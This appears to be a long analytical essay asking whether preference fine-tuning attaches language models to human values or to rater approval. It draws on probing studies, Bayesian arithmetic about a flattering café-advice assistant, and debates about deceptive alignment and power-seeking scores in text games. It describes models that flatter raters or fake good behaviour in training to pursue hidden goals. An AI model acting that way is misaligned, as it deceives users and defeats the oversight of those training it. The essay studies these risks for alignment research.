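In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) compared fine-tuned models with people on 500 ETHICS scenarios, collecting fresh verdicts from three human annotators on each. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict on between 88.3% and 88.9% of the scenarios. The annotators agreed with one another 88.1% of the time, but that figure measures agreement between pairs of annotators, not agreement with the majority. If every scenario had three verdicts, pairwise agreement of 88.1% would mean a two-to-one split on about 18% of them, so the average annotator sided with the majority about 94% of the time. The annotators had an advantage, because each one's verdict counted toward the majority. The models come close to a typical annotator on these questions but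 probably don't quite match one.

### Looking for the concept inside

A model's answers can't show whether it represents values simply, so researchers have looked at its internal activity. The usual tool is a linear probe. As a model reads a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, h. A probe gives each number a weight, adds up the results and tests whether the total is high or low:

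score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

The weights w define a direction in the model's activations, and b sets the threshold. If a rule this simple can separate harmful acts from harmless ones, the model already largely represents harm, and later training may need only a small adjustment to use that representation.

Freire, Tan and Emmons (2023), in *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings*, made an early attempt to find a representation of human wellbeing in language models. They worked mostly with embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers instead of continuing it. Their data were pairs of situations from the ETHICS dataset, such as buying a toothbrush with soft bristles or one whose bristles hurt the gums, with human judgements of which was more pleasant. Without using these judgements, they took the difference between a model's activity for the two orderings of each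 pair and found the single direction along which those differences varied most. They then used the judgements only to decide which end of that direction meant "more pleasant".

With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, that one direction sorted 73.7% of the test pairs correctly. An older language model, BERT-large, reached 74.6% after training on the benchmark's full set of labelled examples. The ada-002 result supports premise 2, since labels contributed little more than one bit of information to it. But it was the best of many combinations of model, prompt and method, accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, and larger models were not reliably better. The direction tracks how pleasant a situation is, which is only a small part of what people value.

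Later studies examined base models directly and treated morality as several separate concerns. Many use moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that moral judgement draws on care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in later versions, liberty. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained a probe for each of the six on base models from the Allen Institute's OLMo family, relatives of Olmo 3. Each probe was trained on 32 sentences about its concern and 32 matched neutral sentences. At its best layer, each probe correctly classified every sentence held out from training.

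The same paper tracked the smallest model through the first 36,000 steps of pretraining. The probes did no better than chance on the untrained network, but their accuracy reached 73% after 1,000 steps and 97% by step 5,000, so the model could distinguish moral subject matter early in pretraining. The six directions also overlapped. Their average cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was about 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral concepts, including tense and grammaticality. This overlap is the closest thing in this evidence to a general concept of morality, but Reblitz-Richardson notes that it might only reflect the emotional charge of moral sentences.

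These probes, however, learned only to tell moral sentences from neutral ones, not right from wrong. One of the paper's test sentences describes a nurse who gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. A probe can flag this as a conflict between care and authority even if the model has no view on whether she did right. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model represents the tension in such dilemmas and not a settled judgement. The experiment doesn't show that a settled judgement is absent, because no probe was trained to detect one.

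In a companion paper, *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), probes on the same small base model reached about 97% accuracy when a sentence and its neutral twin differed by one morally loaded word, but levelled off near 77% when the moral meaning depended on how several words fit together. The near-perfect scores therefore call for caution, because some of the early success comes from a model learning which words are disapproving.

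Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, used larger models and messier text. They compared seven base models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, with their fine-tuned versions. To find a direction for each of five moral foundations, they averaged a model's activity over about 200 short scenarios and subtracted its average over contrasting ones. They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In all 35 combinations of base model and foundation, the labelled posts tended to score higher along that foundation's direction than comparison posts did. In the weakest cases, a labelled post beat a comparison post little more than 55% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Real posts are harder to sort than the short sentences that a language model wrote for Reblitz-Richardson's probes.

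Fine-tuning strengthened some of these directions and weakened others, but it didn't create them, which supports premise 1. Yu and colleagues also tested whether the models use these directions by adding them to a model's activity while it answered a standard questionnaire about moral attitudes. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral foundation, the answers shifted in proportion to the amount added. This is stronger evidence than probing alone, which might find information that the model stores but never uses. However, the test only measured answers about morality, and although it shows that a model can be steered along these directions, it doesn't show whether training would steer it that way.

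This evidence partly supports premise 2. Researchers can find directions for moral subject matter from a few dozen or a few hundred examples, but they have found separate directions for care, loyalty, authority and so on, and none for human values as a whole. Anyone using these directions to aim a model at human values would have to decide how much weight to give each one, and people disagree about that.

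### Less familiar cases

A concept should also work on cases that the model hasn't met. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) tested this with four models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini. Their ratings were close to people's on 30 moral scenarios from earlier research. The researchers then changed a few words in the scenarios to alter their meaning. People thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, but the models largely rated the two campaigns alike. All four models are weak by 2026 standards, and a current one would probably notice the difference. But the experiment shows how a model can match people's ratings on well-known scenarios by recognising them.

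The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an early experiment that suggests the opposite. In cases where someone might excusably break a rule, models predicted people's judgements better when the prompt led them to reason step by step. As with the coherence method, a model could do better than its first answer suggested.

Other studies compare people's reasons with models' reasons, on the theory that two judges who agree for different reasons will disagree on new cases. Machidon and colleagues asked annotators and models to choose, from a list of ten principles such as harm, honesty and gratitude, the ones that made an act wrong. They measured overlap by dividing the number of principles two judges shared by the number that either had chosen. If one person chooses harm and justice and another chooses harm and gratitude, their overlap is one third.

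On commonsense questions, the reasons two people gave overlapped by 0.42 on average, and those of a person and a model by 0.35. On questions about duties and excuses, the figures were 0.27 and 0.24. Machidon and colleagues take this as evidence that people and models can agree on verdicts for different moral reasons. The gap is real but small, and people don't agree much about reasons among themselves. Models from the leading companies agreed with one another far more, at 0.69 on the commonsense questions. The paper acknowledges that the reasons a model lists may have little to do with what produced its verdict.

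In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) had five fine-tuned models rate a doctor who discovers billing fraud and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. In the main comparison, the models' average ratings of the doctor's character across these four versions had correlations of between 0.90 and 0.95 with people's. But a high correlation can easily arise with only four averages. One of the models, a small Llama, had a correlation of 0.92 even though it rated the doctor who went to the newspaper no higher than the one who said nothing.

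The models also explained the doctor's behaviour differently than people did. People rated a doctor who reported the fraud as no more eager to help others than one who kept silent, but as more hostile. Every model rated the reporting doctor as more eager to help, by between 0.65 and 3.52 points on a six-point scale, and none attributed as much extra hostility to that doctor as people did. A model that judges whistleblowers this charitably would presumably misjudge one who acted out of revenge. Wu and Dreher tested no base models, so they can't say whether this charitable judgement comes from pretraining or fine-tuning.

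None of these cases is very unfamiliar. Testing the model on truly new cases would be hard because, as with the daughter and the chatbot, people haven't agreed on an answer to mark it against. The evidence for premise 1 is therefore strong for everyday situations, fair for unusual variations on them, and almost absent for the strange situations that advanced AI might create.

### Whose values

Every score so far measures agreement with a particular group of people. The Norm Bank group was mostly educated Americans, and the ETHICS group was English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain. Freire and colleagues describe their pleasantness labels as the perspective of a typical person from the US. A base model that agrees with the Norm Bank 81% of the time may agree less with people in Lagos or Jakarta, and none of these experiments would show that.

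*Agentic Large Language Models* cites research in which models' moral judgements changed with the language of the prompt, matching human judgements well in some languages and badly in others. Yu and colleagues cite work suggesting that English-heavy training text tilts models towards the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and that the tilt may persist even in models trained on many languages. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different companies' models weighted the moral foundations differently, and that each company's larger and more capable models were further from a sample of human respondents. The study used a small sample of questions and answers and compared the models with only one group of people, so the trend with size is only suggestive. If the trend holds, more capable models aren't necessarily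 closer to what people say they value, though fine-tuning could be the cause of the trend.

A test by Alizadeh and colleagues shows how hard this is to measure. They combined 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 descriptions of people, such as "immigrants" or "people from North Korea", and checked whether models affirmed everyone's rights. Base models failed on 12.0% of the statements and chat models on 9.9%, while the coherence method cut failures to 4.1%. All of them did much better when the statement said that a group should have a right rather than that it has one. The researchers read this as a sign that the models have learned people's aspirations against bias, but the models may also just be describing the world correctly. In practice, not everyone in North Korea is free to leave the country, yet the test counts a model's denial that they are as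 a moral failing. Only the "should" wording tests for values.

A base model probably has many concepts of what particular people value, alongside whatever it has learned about the phrase "human values", so it may be a mistake to look for a single concept. To predict sermons, court judgments, gang memoirs and arguments between neighbours, it needs some idea of what each kind of writer approves of. Cultural skew would then mean that some of these concepts are better developed than others, or that the model uses them by default. Fine-tuned models, at least, don't switch between them readily. When Wu and Dreher gave their models short descriptions of the respondent to imagine, a difference in age of nearly 16 years changed the ratings by at most 0.22 points.

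Even a perfect record of what everyone says would leave out part of what they want. Wentworth said on the AXRP podcast that people "have no idea what they like". His example was someone who names kale salad as a favourite food, an answer he suspected had more to do with impressing others than with enjoying the salad. That answer still counts under the ordinary sense of human values, so a language model that predicts it has got that sense right.

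Wentworth gave a further reason why the idealised sense is harder to reach. A person's values apply to things as that person understands them. Someone may care about the honour of his family or the health of his soul, and it isn't clear how those concerns would translate into a more accurate picture of the world, in which some of the things he cared about may not appear. If people's concepts are natural abstractions, many of them should carry over. Wentworth thinks that is likely for the concepts of trees and other people. Neither he nor Byrnes has given a reason to expect it of the values themselves, and the experiments can't provide one because they all score models against what people say now.

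## Why fine-tuning might attach to human values and not to a proxy

A base model that can tell right from wrong in everyday cases can also predict flattery, hypocrisy and what a tired reviewer will approve. Preference training could connect the model's behaviour to any of these. The main theoretical reason to expect training to connect behaviour to human values is that this may require the smallest change to the model.

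### What a goal costs once the concepts exist

Yudkowsky argued that a full description of human values would be long. But a model that already has the concept doesn't need to store a second copy to pursue it. It needs what researchers call a pointer, which works like the instruction "go for that", where "that" refers to the concept. Once the model has the concepts, the extra information needed to pick out a goal can be measured in bits. Each bit answers one yes-or-no question, which halves the list of candidates.

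The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments for scheming* (2023), roughly estimated how much smaller a pointer to a concept could be than the concept itself. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Then honesty takes up at most about a million parameters. Suppose also that the model has 2^50 concepts, roughly a million billion, any of which could become its goal. Fifty bits are enough to give each concept its own label, so a pointer needs at most 50 bits. If one parameter stores one bit, aiming the model at honesty takes about 50 extra parameters, compared with up to a million for the concept itself.

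Carlsmith doubts that complicated concepts are much harder to point at than simple ones. He compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, a Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent things. Wabi-sabi may take more parameters to represent, but the instruction "go for that" is the same length for both. Pointing at wabi-sabi would take more information if the model kept its concepts in a numbered list with the simplest first. If pleasure were number 15 and wabi-sabi number 125,355, their numbers would take 4 and 17 binary digits, a difference of 13 bits. Nobody knows whether networks work anything like this.

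On this reasoning, fine-tuning needs little information to target human values. The probing studies found separate directions for care, fairness, loyalty and other moral concerns, and none for human values as a whole, but weighting the separate directions adds little to the information needed. If training had to choose one of sixteen weights for each of six concerns, the weights would take 24 bits, in addition to the information needed to identify the six directions.

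Pretraining also makes the raters' approval an easy target for fine-tuning, because the text is full of product reviews, exam marking, sales advice and, by now, discussion of how companies train chatbots. Sam Marks, who later co-wrote *The Persona Selection Model*, raised this problem in a comment on Steven Byrnes's essay *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023). He imagined people pressing a thumbs-up button throughout fine-tuning exactly when they are happy with an answer, and asked whether the model would come to value happy people or pressed buttons. He thought the answer wasn't obvious, because both would be about equally simple concepts for an AI that understands the world well enough.

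So a low cost isn't enough for premise 3. Either values must be cheaper than approval, or the labels must favour them.

### The business plan in bits

Suppose again that raters compare an honest answer with a flattering one for each of many business plans. An idealised learner could consider two theories of their choices. On the values theory, raters pick the better advice. On the approval theory, they pick whatever pleases them. A Bayesian learner starts with odds between the theories and updates them after each label:

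new odds = old odds × P(label if values) / P(label if approval)

Suppose it takes 10 fewer bits to point to values than to approval, and the learner halves a theory's starting probability for each bit it requires. Values then start with odds of 2^10, or 1,024, to 1 over approval. Suppose also that, under each theory, any label has a 5% chance of being wrong.

On most plans the theories predict the same choice, so the rater's label doesn't change the odds between them. They differ when, for example, a founder has put her savings into a café with a flaw that few raters would spot. The approval theory gives the flattering answer a 95% chance of being picked over the honest one, while the values theory gives it 5%. If the rater picks the flattering answer, the odds move towards the approval theory by a factor of 19, or log₂(19) ≈ 4.25 bits.

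| Labels that side with approval against values | Lead for values, in bits | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 1,024 to 1 for values |
| 1 | 5.8 | 54 to 1 for values |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.8 to 1 for values |
| 3 | −2.7 | 6.7 to 1 for approval |
| 10 | −32.5 | 6 billion to 1 for approval |

The learner still favors values after two labels that side with approval against values, but not after three. In a set of 1,000 comparisons, a 0.1% rate of such labels produces only one, while a 1% rate produces ten, enough to make the learner almost certain that the raters reward whatever pleases them. Each label that sides with values against approval moves the odds back by the same 4.25 bits, so the outcome depends on the difference between the two counts.

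Raters' mistakes count against the values theory only if the approval theory predicts them. If the 20% of choices that were flattering in the original example were random, the honest answer would always be the best guess at what a rater would approve of, and the two theories would fit equally well. If those choices all involved founders who had mentioned their savings, 200 labels in 1,000 would favor the approval theory, and the values theory would need an advantage of about 850 bits in prior probability to match it.

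A head start that large is implausible. If every pointer takes at most Carlsmith's 50 bits to specify, no goal can lead another by more than 50 bits, and twelve labels would erase that. A lead lasts somewhat longer if the learner expects more errors. If it allows for 20% label error, each label shifts the balance by only 2 bits, so five labels would cancel a 10-bit lead and a sixth would reverse it. But the lead is fixed, while the evidence against it can keep growing as training continues.

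The learner might also find a compromise, such as "give good advice, except to people who have staked their savings". If this rule takes 15 more bits to specify than plain values, four labels are enough to outweigh the difference. The resulting assistant would be honest with nearly everyone, so the exception would be hard to notice.

The 10 bits are an assumption, chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Nobody has measured how many fewer bits a real model needs to specify human values than to specify approval, or shown that it needs fewer at all.

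### Wentworth's window

This arithmetic helps to explain why Wentworth thought his own proposal would probably fail. In *Alignment By Default*, he treats any data about what people want as a proxy for their values, and considers what happens if the data are too noisy to distinguish the proxy from the values. A learner with access to a pretrained model could then score well by using that model's concept of human values as "a proxy for our proxy".

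For fine-tuning to attach to human values, the data must be good enough to direct the learner to them, but not so revealing that the learner can work out how the raters behave. The first requirement is easy to meet in the toy model. Picking one goal out of 2^50 equally likely ones takes 50 bits. A comparison with a 5% chance of error gives about 0.7 bits at best, so around 70 well-chosen comparisons could be enough.

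The second requirement is much harder to meet. With a 10-bit head start, the learner can tolerate only two more labels that favor approval than labels that count against it on the plans where the theories differ. OpenAI's contractors ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT. Three predictable mistakes in 33,000 would be one in 11,000, a far lower error rate than any group of people ranking chatbot answers is likely to achieve. A larger data set would require an even lower rate. Wentworth warned that the window between the two requirements "may not even exist".

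Wentworth expected most training objectives to be so far from human values that even a little data would reveal the difference. He saw some hope in trial and error, since developers could try many objectives and keep the systems that seem to do roughly what people want. But this process also keeps systems that only look as if they work. He thought this was the most likely way for the plan to fail, and noted that it could happen without the system intending to deceive anyone. He put the chance of this step succeeding at 10 to 20%.

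In this calculation, a correct label on a plan where the theories differ favours values by 4.25 bits, while a correct label on an easy plan favours neither theory. Developers could therefore improve the odds by paying experts to look for tempting, subtly flawed plans and label them honestly. Experimenters can also build data sets where the two theories differ and see which one a real model follows. But honest labelling requires developers to recognise the flaws themselves, and the most worrying cases are those where they can't.

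### How gradient descent differs from the ideal

The Bayesian learner considers every theory at once and compares their totals. Gradient descent, the algorithm that trains neural networks, starts from one network and makes many small changes, each of which slightly reduces the network's errors on a few examples. It might end up where the Bayesian learner would, or get stuck along the way.

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), calls these possibilities low and high path dependence. If path dependence is low, similar training runs end with much the same model, the simplest one that fits the data, and counting bits is a reasonable guide. He cites work by Mingard and colleagues, who found that the chance of gradient descent finding a particular solution was similar to the chance of getting that solution by drawing networks at random and keeping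 those that fit the data.

If path dependence is high, early accidents in training can decide the result. Hubinger's evidence for high path dependence includes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned the language model BERT many times on the same data. Some of the models behaved alike on new tests and others completely differently. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence, but thought high path dependence was a real possibility too.

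The BERT result may be more relevant to premise 3 than the result from Mingard and colleagues, who studied training from random starting points. Preference training starts from a network that already has many concepts, and which of these it picks up may depend on which are already closely connected to the model's answers.

If the answer that best fits human values is also the one raters approve of in nearly all of the first few thousand comparisons, training might connect the assistant's answers to values, and later labels might only make small corrections. But once an assistant predicts most labels correctly, the labels it still gets wrong have the most influence on further training, and these are the ones where raters preferred flattery. Marks suggested that developers might avoid this by stopping training early, before the model learns to deceive its raters, but he wanted a stronger argument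 that its values would be robust enough by then.

Gradient descent can also strengthen two habits at once rather than fit a single theory. The assistant might then be frank for most purposes but flattering when there are strong enough signs that the reader is sensitive. In that case the odds in the table don't apply, because the result is a mixture whose proportions nobody can calculate from the number of labels.

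### Whether a deceptive goal is simpler still

Training data can contain evidence that an assistant is seeking approval, because it and an honest assistant would answer differently about some plans. Hubinger is more worried about models for which there is no such evidence. He calls a model deceptively aligned if it has some unrelated long-term goal and behaves well in training only because it expects this to help it reach that goal later.

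He illustrates this with an analogy he credits to Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher. God wants people to follow the Bible, and three people follow it for different reasons that an observer couldn't distinguish from their conduct alone. Jesus wants exactly what God wants. Martin Luther wants to do whatever the Bible turns out to require. Blaise Pascal would rather study mathematics, but follows the Bible to stay out of hell.

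Hubinger then asks which kind of model is simplest. He divides a model into a world model, a procedure for pursuing goals, and a goal. Every model that does well on hard enough training needs roughly the same world model and procedure, so the difference lies in the goal. A model like Jesus must contain everything its trainers want. A model like Luther needs a pointer to the right source of instructions. A model like Pascal, which is deceptive, can have any long-term goal, including the simplest one, such as making as many paperclips as possible. The more complicated the trainers' wishes are, the simpler the deceptive model is by comparison.

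Hubinger thinks the pointer is hard to get right. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees has a simple pointer to its mother, which fails if the first thing it sees is a farmer. Learning later who its mother is won't help, because it cares about the first thing it saw. Training would have to correct the pointer repeatedly as new cases exposed its mistakes. A deceptive model avoids this problem, because it uses everything it learns about its trainers' wishes to imitate a model that shares them. If path dependence is high, Hubinger therefore expects training to find deception easily. Training only has to turn a short-term proxy, such as wanting gold coins in a video game, into a desire for gold coins in the long term. The model can already plan well enough to work out that deceiving its trainers would help it get them.

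Carlsmith accepts that deceptive goals may be simpler but thinks the saving could be tiny. A deceptive model has to understand honesty and helpfulness to fake them, so it saves only on the pointer that picks out which concept is its goal. A saving of 50 parameters would be one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. He adds that if training really searched for the simplest possible goal, it might produce a model whose goal was to maximise hydrogen even if nobody had mentioned hydrogen in training, which he finds hard to believe.

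Whether 50 bits is tiny depends on how simplicity affects the outcome of training. It is a negligible share of the network's capacity. But if each bit halves the probability of a model, as in the café calculation, a 50-bit advantage means odds of about a million billion to one. Since a deceptive model gives the same answers as an honest one throughout training, no label would reduce those odds. Hubinger's argument needs something like this second assumption, which Carlsmith declines to make.

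One reader also questioned whether the deceptive model even avoids storing a pointer. To behave well, it has to locate its trainers' wishes in its world model and act on them, so it would seem to need a pointer to them too. Hubinger answers that a deceptive model doesn't have to store this in its parameters, because it can work out what its trainers want each time it runs, from its goal and its general knowledge. This takes extra computation, and he concedes that deceptive models do worse on speed.

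Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University and one of the best-known critics of these arguments, replied that deep learning favours short circuits more than short descriptions. Short circuits are computations that pass through few layers of the network. They can sit in many different places, while a computation that needs every layer fits in only one way, so many more settings of the parameters produce the short ones. Deriving good behaviour from an unrelated goal takes extra steps, which makes it less likely to arise than good behaviour that comes directly from values.

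The strength of this reply depends on how deep the network is compared with the task. Suppose a network has 40 layers and each reasoning step takes one layer. If honest behaviour needs 36 steps and deception needs 38, there are 91,390 ways to place the honest computation and 780 ways to place the deceptive one, a difference of about 7 bits. If they need 20 and 22 steps, there are about 138 billion ways and 113 billion ways, a difference of about a quarter of a bit. Current models can also write out long chains of reasoning before answering, which spreads the extra steps over many passes through the network and further weakens the penalty on deception.

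Hubinger also gave a simple counting version of his argument, that there are more possible Pascals than Luthers. Pope and Nora Belrose criticise this version in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They note that a similar count would imply that neural networks always memorise their training examples and fail on new ones, because far more functions do that than generalise well. Real networks often generalise, so the number of possible bad outcomes is, by itself, weak evidence of how often training will produce them.

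Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, goes further and puts the chance of deceptive alignment below 1%. But he explicitly sets aside models that try to maximise reward directly and exploit flaws in how people judge them. Even if he is right, the flattering café assistant is still possible, because it has only learned what earns a good rating and needs no secret long-term plan.

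### "AI is easy to control"

Belrose and Pope made a broader case for optimism in "AI is easy to control" (2023), where they estimated the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. They argued that values can't be very complex, because nearly everyone in a society shares and understands them. Science can keep growing more complicated because specialists divide it between them, but values have to be simple enough for children to learn within a few years. They concluded that a machine should learn values early, before it is capable of anything catastrophic, and that an AI that learned morality first would want to help people keep it moral as it became more powerful.

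They also argued that gradient descent gives developers far more control over a network than parents or governments have over people, because it adjusts the network's internal connections directly. If a model were secretly planning murder, training would tend to take apart the circuitry behind the plan and reuse it to improve performance. Critics replied that this works only if the plan lowers performance. If a model behaves perfectly in training because it expects to be caught misbehaving, gradient descent has little to correct.

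Soares responded in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* (2023), after skimming the essay. He thought its section on values confused knowing what people want with caring about it. Pope replied in the comments that Soares had misread their argument. He said their claim was that human values are easier than other features to learn and to "hook up to decision making", so a system growing steadily more capable would be aligned before it could destroy civilisation.

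Pope's version is an argument for premise 3 because it compares how hard values are to learn with how hard the alternatives are. But the example of children doesn't support it very well. Byrnes argues that parents deserve little more credit for children growing into kind adults than for their growing four-chambered hearts. Evolution gave children innate drives, including some connected with compassion, and he thinks nobody knows exactly what those drives are. If so, children show that values are easy to learn for someone who starts with human drives, which a language model doesn't have. Children also learn very early what pleases their parents, which is the equivalent of the approval theory.

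Byrnes mainly objected to the essay's scope. He found many of its arguments plausible if the most powerful future systems are trained much as language models are, though he found the pessimists' arguments plausible too. But he expects the most powerful systems to learn continually from their own experience, more as brains do, and he asked Belrose and Pope to say that their essay wouldn't apply to systems of that kind. Belrose refused because she thought the arguments would hold for almost any system whose developers adjust its internal connections directly. She also rejected Byrnes's claim that brains separate beliefs cleanly from desires. If she is right about that, learning a concept may bring a system closer to being motivated by it than the toy model of prediction and scoring suggests.

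Marks agreed with more of the essay. He accepted that AI systems could learn to imitate human value judgements without much difficulty. He was very optimistic about language models not much smarter than the smartest people, but more worried about systems far beyond that. He argued that if the reward consistently favours looking good over being good, a learner's built-in preference for values "won't save us". The café calculation gives the same result, since accumulating evidence eventually outweighs a fixed head start.

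He added that the problem might appear suddenly. Training can't reward a model for tricking its judges until the model can trick them, and a model can't come to value a thumbs-up button before it knows that the button exists. Good behaviour in weaker models is therefore compatible with both theories. This also limits Pope's argument about learning values early. What matters is the order in which training rewards each goal, and it may start to reward the goal of approval only when a model understands its judges better than they understand its work.

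### The comparison with evolution

Soares's other reply was an analogy that pessimists have used for years. Natural selection favoured human ancestors who left more descendants. It gave them drives, such as a taste for sugar and fat and a desire for sex, that served this end in their environment. Their descendants now understand genetics and have invented ice cream and birth control. Soares stresses that people understand the facts of reproduction but never came to care about genetic fitness as such, and their drives stopped serving it once their abilities and surroundings changed. He compares current AI models to squirrels. You can infer almost nothing about what squirrels would do if they were cleverer from the fact that they don't use contraception.

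Pope thinks the analogy is worthless, because evolution and machine learning differ in the details that produced the outcome. One difference is the feedback they use. Evolution can only select among whole organisms by whether they reproduce, whereas gradient descent calculates how each connection in a network should change to reduce an error. In 2023 Pope won a $50,000 prize from the funder Open Philanthropy for an essay attacking a related argument, the "sharp left turn", according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*. That argument holds that an AI's abilities could suddenly spread to new areas while its good behaviour failed to follow.

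In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith noted that natural selection couldn't have aimed human motivation at genetic fitness, because people had no concept of it until very recently. AI systems, however, have concepts like honesty and helpfulness much earlier in their development. He accepts that a model can understand these concepts without being motivated by them, but he thinks that having them so early makes them more likely to shape its motives.

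A difference in order considerably weakens the analogy between human evolution and fine-tuning. Human drives formed over a very long time before anyone had the concept of genetic fitness, and people have understood genes for only a few generations. So the fact that people understand fitness and ignore it is evidence that learning a concept late doesn't redirect existing drives. The same is true of Bensinger's genie, whose programmers fixed its goal before it understood them. A language model learns about human values before its preference training, and human evolution provides no example of that order.

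One reader of Carlsmith's essay doubted that learning a concept early makes much difference. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on 15.6 trillion tokens. With that much data, a model could learn an easy concept first and still replace it with a harder one that predicted text slightly better, so being learned first would give the easy concept no lasting advantage.

That is a good objection to the claim that fine-tuning attaches to values because the model learns them before anything else. Carlsmith's point about evolution still holds, since it only requires that the concept of human values exist by the time preference training begins. But the concept of approval also exists by then. Hubinger observed in 2022 that language models had already learned a great deal about how developers train neural networks, because they had to predict the text of machine-learning papers. He thought the models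 of that time knew such facts without recognising that they were themselves in training. But a model can learn that readers like praise without recognising this.

Carlsmith thinks the motives of advanced AI may well turn out strange, and he partly hopes that AI can be safe even if its motives are somewhat strange. His reply to the evolution argument removes one reason to think training can't aim a model at human values, but it gives no reason to think training will do so when raters sometimes reward flattery.

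## What small amounts of fine-tuning change

An idealised learner could pick out one goal from a million billion with about 70 well-chosen comparisons, even if one label in twenty were wrong. Nobody expects a real network to be that efficient, but researchers can fine-tune one on a small set of examples and see how far the effects spread. If they spread well beyond the examples, training has probably drawn on a concept the network already had, though researchers would still need to find out which one.

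### Eighty answers, then a thousand

In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021), Solaiman and Dennison described an early attempt at OpenAI to change GPT-3's behavior with very little data. They chose eight sensitive topics and wrote down the position they wanted the model to take on each. On beauty, for example, the model was supposed to oppose unhealthy standards and treat attractiveness as subjective. A professional writer answered 80 questions in 40 to 340 words each. Seventy covered broad subjects, such as why San Francisco doesn't build more housing, and only ten covered topics on which GPT-3 had done badly. Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters on these answers. As a control, they fine-tuned other copies on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia.

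Raters who didn't know which model had written an answer scored it from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the chosen position. The models trained on the 80 answers beat both the original models and the controls, and their advantage grew with model size. The toxicity scores had the same pattern. The largest model was the most toxic before fine-tuning and the least toxic after it. On most standard tests of ability, the largest model stayed within 1% of its original accuracy.

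This is what the optimistic argument implies. A larger model has learned more from pretraining about both abusive and considerate writing, so fine-tuning on 80 examples has more knowledge to draw on. But the test questions used the same question-and-answer format as the training examples and covered the same eight topics. Results were less consistent when the models completed phrases about social groups. The largest original model's most frequent word about Muslims referred to Islamism. Fine-tuning removed that association, but some smaller fine-tuned models still produced words about terrorism. The largest fine-tuned model had acquired an unintended new association between Muslims and heterosexuality.

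*LIMA* (2023) describes a model with 65 billion parameters that was fine-tuned on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, without preference training. People often judged its answers to be as good as or better than those of heavily trained commercial assistants. The paper proposes the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training mostly teaches it which format to use with users.

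*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared two ways of using 1,000 examples to fine-tune the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model. One copy trained on LIMA's general-purpose examples, while others trained on examples of a particular task, either grade-school mathematics or questions that take several steps to answer. The specialised copies did far better on those tasks, so learning to answer in the style of an assistant doesn't bring out everything that a small amount of training could.

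The hypothesis also supports premise 3 less than it first appears to, because it concerns formats. A thousand good answers might teach a model to sound like a considerate adviser without teaching it to base its choices on consideration for the user. The two café assistants, one honest and one seeking approval, would write in the same helpful format.

### Training on survey answers

One way to test whether fine-tuning changes more than format is to train a model only on ratings of value statements, then see whether it acts differently. In *Survey-to-Behavior*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) wrote 594 statements expressing 20 human values. One statement, for example, expressed a belief that honest communication builds trust. They combined the statements with differently worded survey questions to make 16,000 training samples. Each sample paired a question about how much a statement motivated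 the model's actions with a single-digit answer from 1 to 6.

One study used three fine-tuned models of similar size, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Falcon3. For each training run, the researchers lowered the ratings for one value and kept the model's original ratings for the others. They also trained a control on the original ratings alone, so that any difference would come from the changed value and not from the survey format. On statements the models hadn't seen, ratings for the chosen value fell by about two points on average, and ratings for the other values moved by 0.12 to 0.21 points.

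The next test covered moral judgement, using posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. In one post, the writer had recently got out of debt and refused a friend a large loan. A model that puts less weight on personal security should be more inclined to blame the writer. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled the value at stake in each post and which way the verdict should move. Probability shifted in the expected direction by an average of 11.4 percentage points for Qwen3, 2.9 for Llama and 0.9 for Falcon3.

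The averages include some failures. Training models to value personal security less moved Qwen3's verdicts 34.4 points in the expected direction but Falcon3's 6.4 points in the wrong one. Falcon3's survey ratings for that value had dropped by more than two points, but it did not apply the change to disputes in which the value was at stake. Training on interpersonal conformity failed because the statements for that value were mostly about politeness, such as saying please and smiling at strangers, while the posts were about family quarrels and personal boundaries.

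The last test used MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 text adventure games that tracks how often a player seeks power, breaks moral rules or harms other characters. An agent that chooses at random scores 100 on each measure. Before the new training, Qwen3 scored 128 for power-seeking and 194 for harm to others. Nie and colleagues then lowered its ratings for power and wealth, raised those for universal concern and reliability, and trained it on the edited ratings. Both scores fell to 102. The training data consisted entirely of single digits, so this large change in behavior suggests that the concepts Qwen3 uses to answer questions about its values overlap with those that guide its choices.

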